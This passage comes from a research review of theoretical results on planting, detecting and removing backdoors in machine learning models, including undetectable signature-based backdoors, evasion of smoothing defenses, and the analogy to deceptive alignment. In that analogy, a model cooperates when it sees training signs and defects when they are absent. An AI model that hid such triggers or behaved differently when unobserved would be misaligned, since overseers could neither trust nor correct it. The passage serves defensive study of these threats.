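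These methods clean one answer at a time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to produce a whole clean model if the true function is "Fourier-heavy", roughly a sum of simple patterns that each contribute substantially. Decision trees of limited depth are an example. The defender finds the patterns by querying the suspect model, then uses fresh labeled data to estimate how much each one contributes. For trees whose depth is logarithmic in the number of inputs, this takes polynomial time, while the known method for learning them from random examples takes longer than polynomial time.

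The proofs guarantee that the cleaned output is nearly the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so a dishonest supplier has little influence over it. The defender can check the model's accuracy on random samples, but has to assume that the true function has the required structure. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to a language model's prompts have this structure. Without it, removing a backdoor takes at least as much work as training a new model.

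Here the true function comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input, whereas in Christiano's game the attacker chooses the function and the trigger is random. Christiano's defender must determine whether the original function would have given the same answer on that exact input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require only that answers be accurate on average and beyond the supplier's control.

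An earlier method, which Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed in 2022, averages the model's answers over random changes to the input. It removes backdoors that depend on small changes, but the defender has to know how small those changes are. An attacker who can make larger changes, or corrupt the model's answers on every input near the target, can evade this defense. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) also compares detection with mitigation, but for adversarial inputs.

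### Hiding a function and hiding a change

Proofs about backdoors resemble those about locks. Like the definition of an undetectable backdoor, IND-LL, the strongest definition for locked circuits, requires that an examiner be unable to tell which of two things they received. Researchers in both fields have used one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. But a lock hides what a circuit does, while an undetectable backdoor hides that someone tampered with a model.

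A lock can be secure even when everyone knows it is there, as with a universal circuit, which plainly needs a key. With a backdoor, the examiner must not learn that a key exists, though the model's ordinary behavior can be completely public.

The examiner of a signature-based backdoor may therefore query both the clean and the backdoored model freely, whereas the attacker in the IND-LL game must not have access to a working chip.

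Indistinguishability obfuscation is only guaranteed to hide the difference between two programs if they compute the same function. A clean model and a backdoored one compute different functions, even if they differ on very few inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore note that obfuscation alone isn't enough for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues also need one-way functions, and their honest models must look obfuscated too, whereas a chip designer doesn't have to make a locked chip look like an unlocked one.

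Hiding a change can also add much less overhead than hiding a function. Planting a backdoor in a random-feature network only requires choosing its random numbers differently, so the backdoored network is no larger or slower than a clean one.

### What the proofs imply for ordinary training

These worst-case results show that an attacker who designs a model in a particular way can hide a backdoor from every efficient examiner, but not that backdoors planted by ordinary training are equally well hidden. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted with corrupted training data are probably not undetectable in their sense, because existing statistical defenses can detect the traces. The scanners that found backdoors in language models therefore don't contradict the proofs.

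The white-box proofs also don't cover a typical language model, because they require either obfuscation or random layers whose distribution the examiner knows. Training changes the weights throughout a language model, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the resulting weights. Without that formula, it is hard to prove that a backdoored model looks like a clean one.

Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to make undetectable backdoors more practical. Choudhary and colleagues work with pretrained image classifiers. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, report that weight-based defenses were ineffective against their backdoor. They give a proof for an idealized setting but acknowledge that they have not proved full white-box undetectability. Their evidence for real networks is therefore like evidence that a logic lock has resisted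 known attacks, and a new detection method might succeed.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which nobody plants the backdoor. The model would learn to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and to stop cooperating when those signs are missing, so inputs without the signs would act as the trigger. The researchers' game is winnable because the trigger is random, and they point out that the analogy is weakest here, since the trigger in deceptive alignment arises from the training data and the model's design.

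This especially weakens the voting defense. If ordinary training produced the hidden behavior, training new models on similar data could produce it again, and they would vote for the wrong answer too. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defenses that examine how a model computes its answer, as the depth check does for decision trees, but they have few examples.

Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. A trained network may still be obfuscated in the looser sense that people can't work out how it functions, which could also make a trigger hard to recognize. But an auditor inside the company that trained the model may have the training data and a full record of training. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the secret used to build the original circuit could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues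 suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function was produced, to see whether that makes an efficient defense possible.
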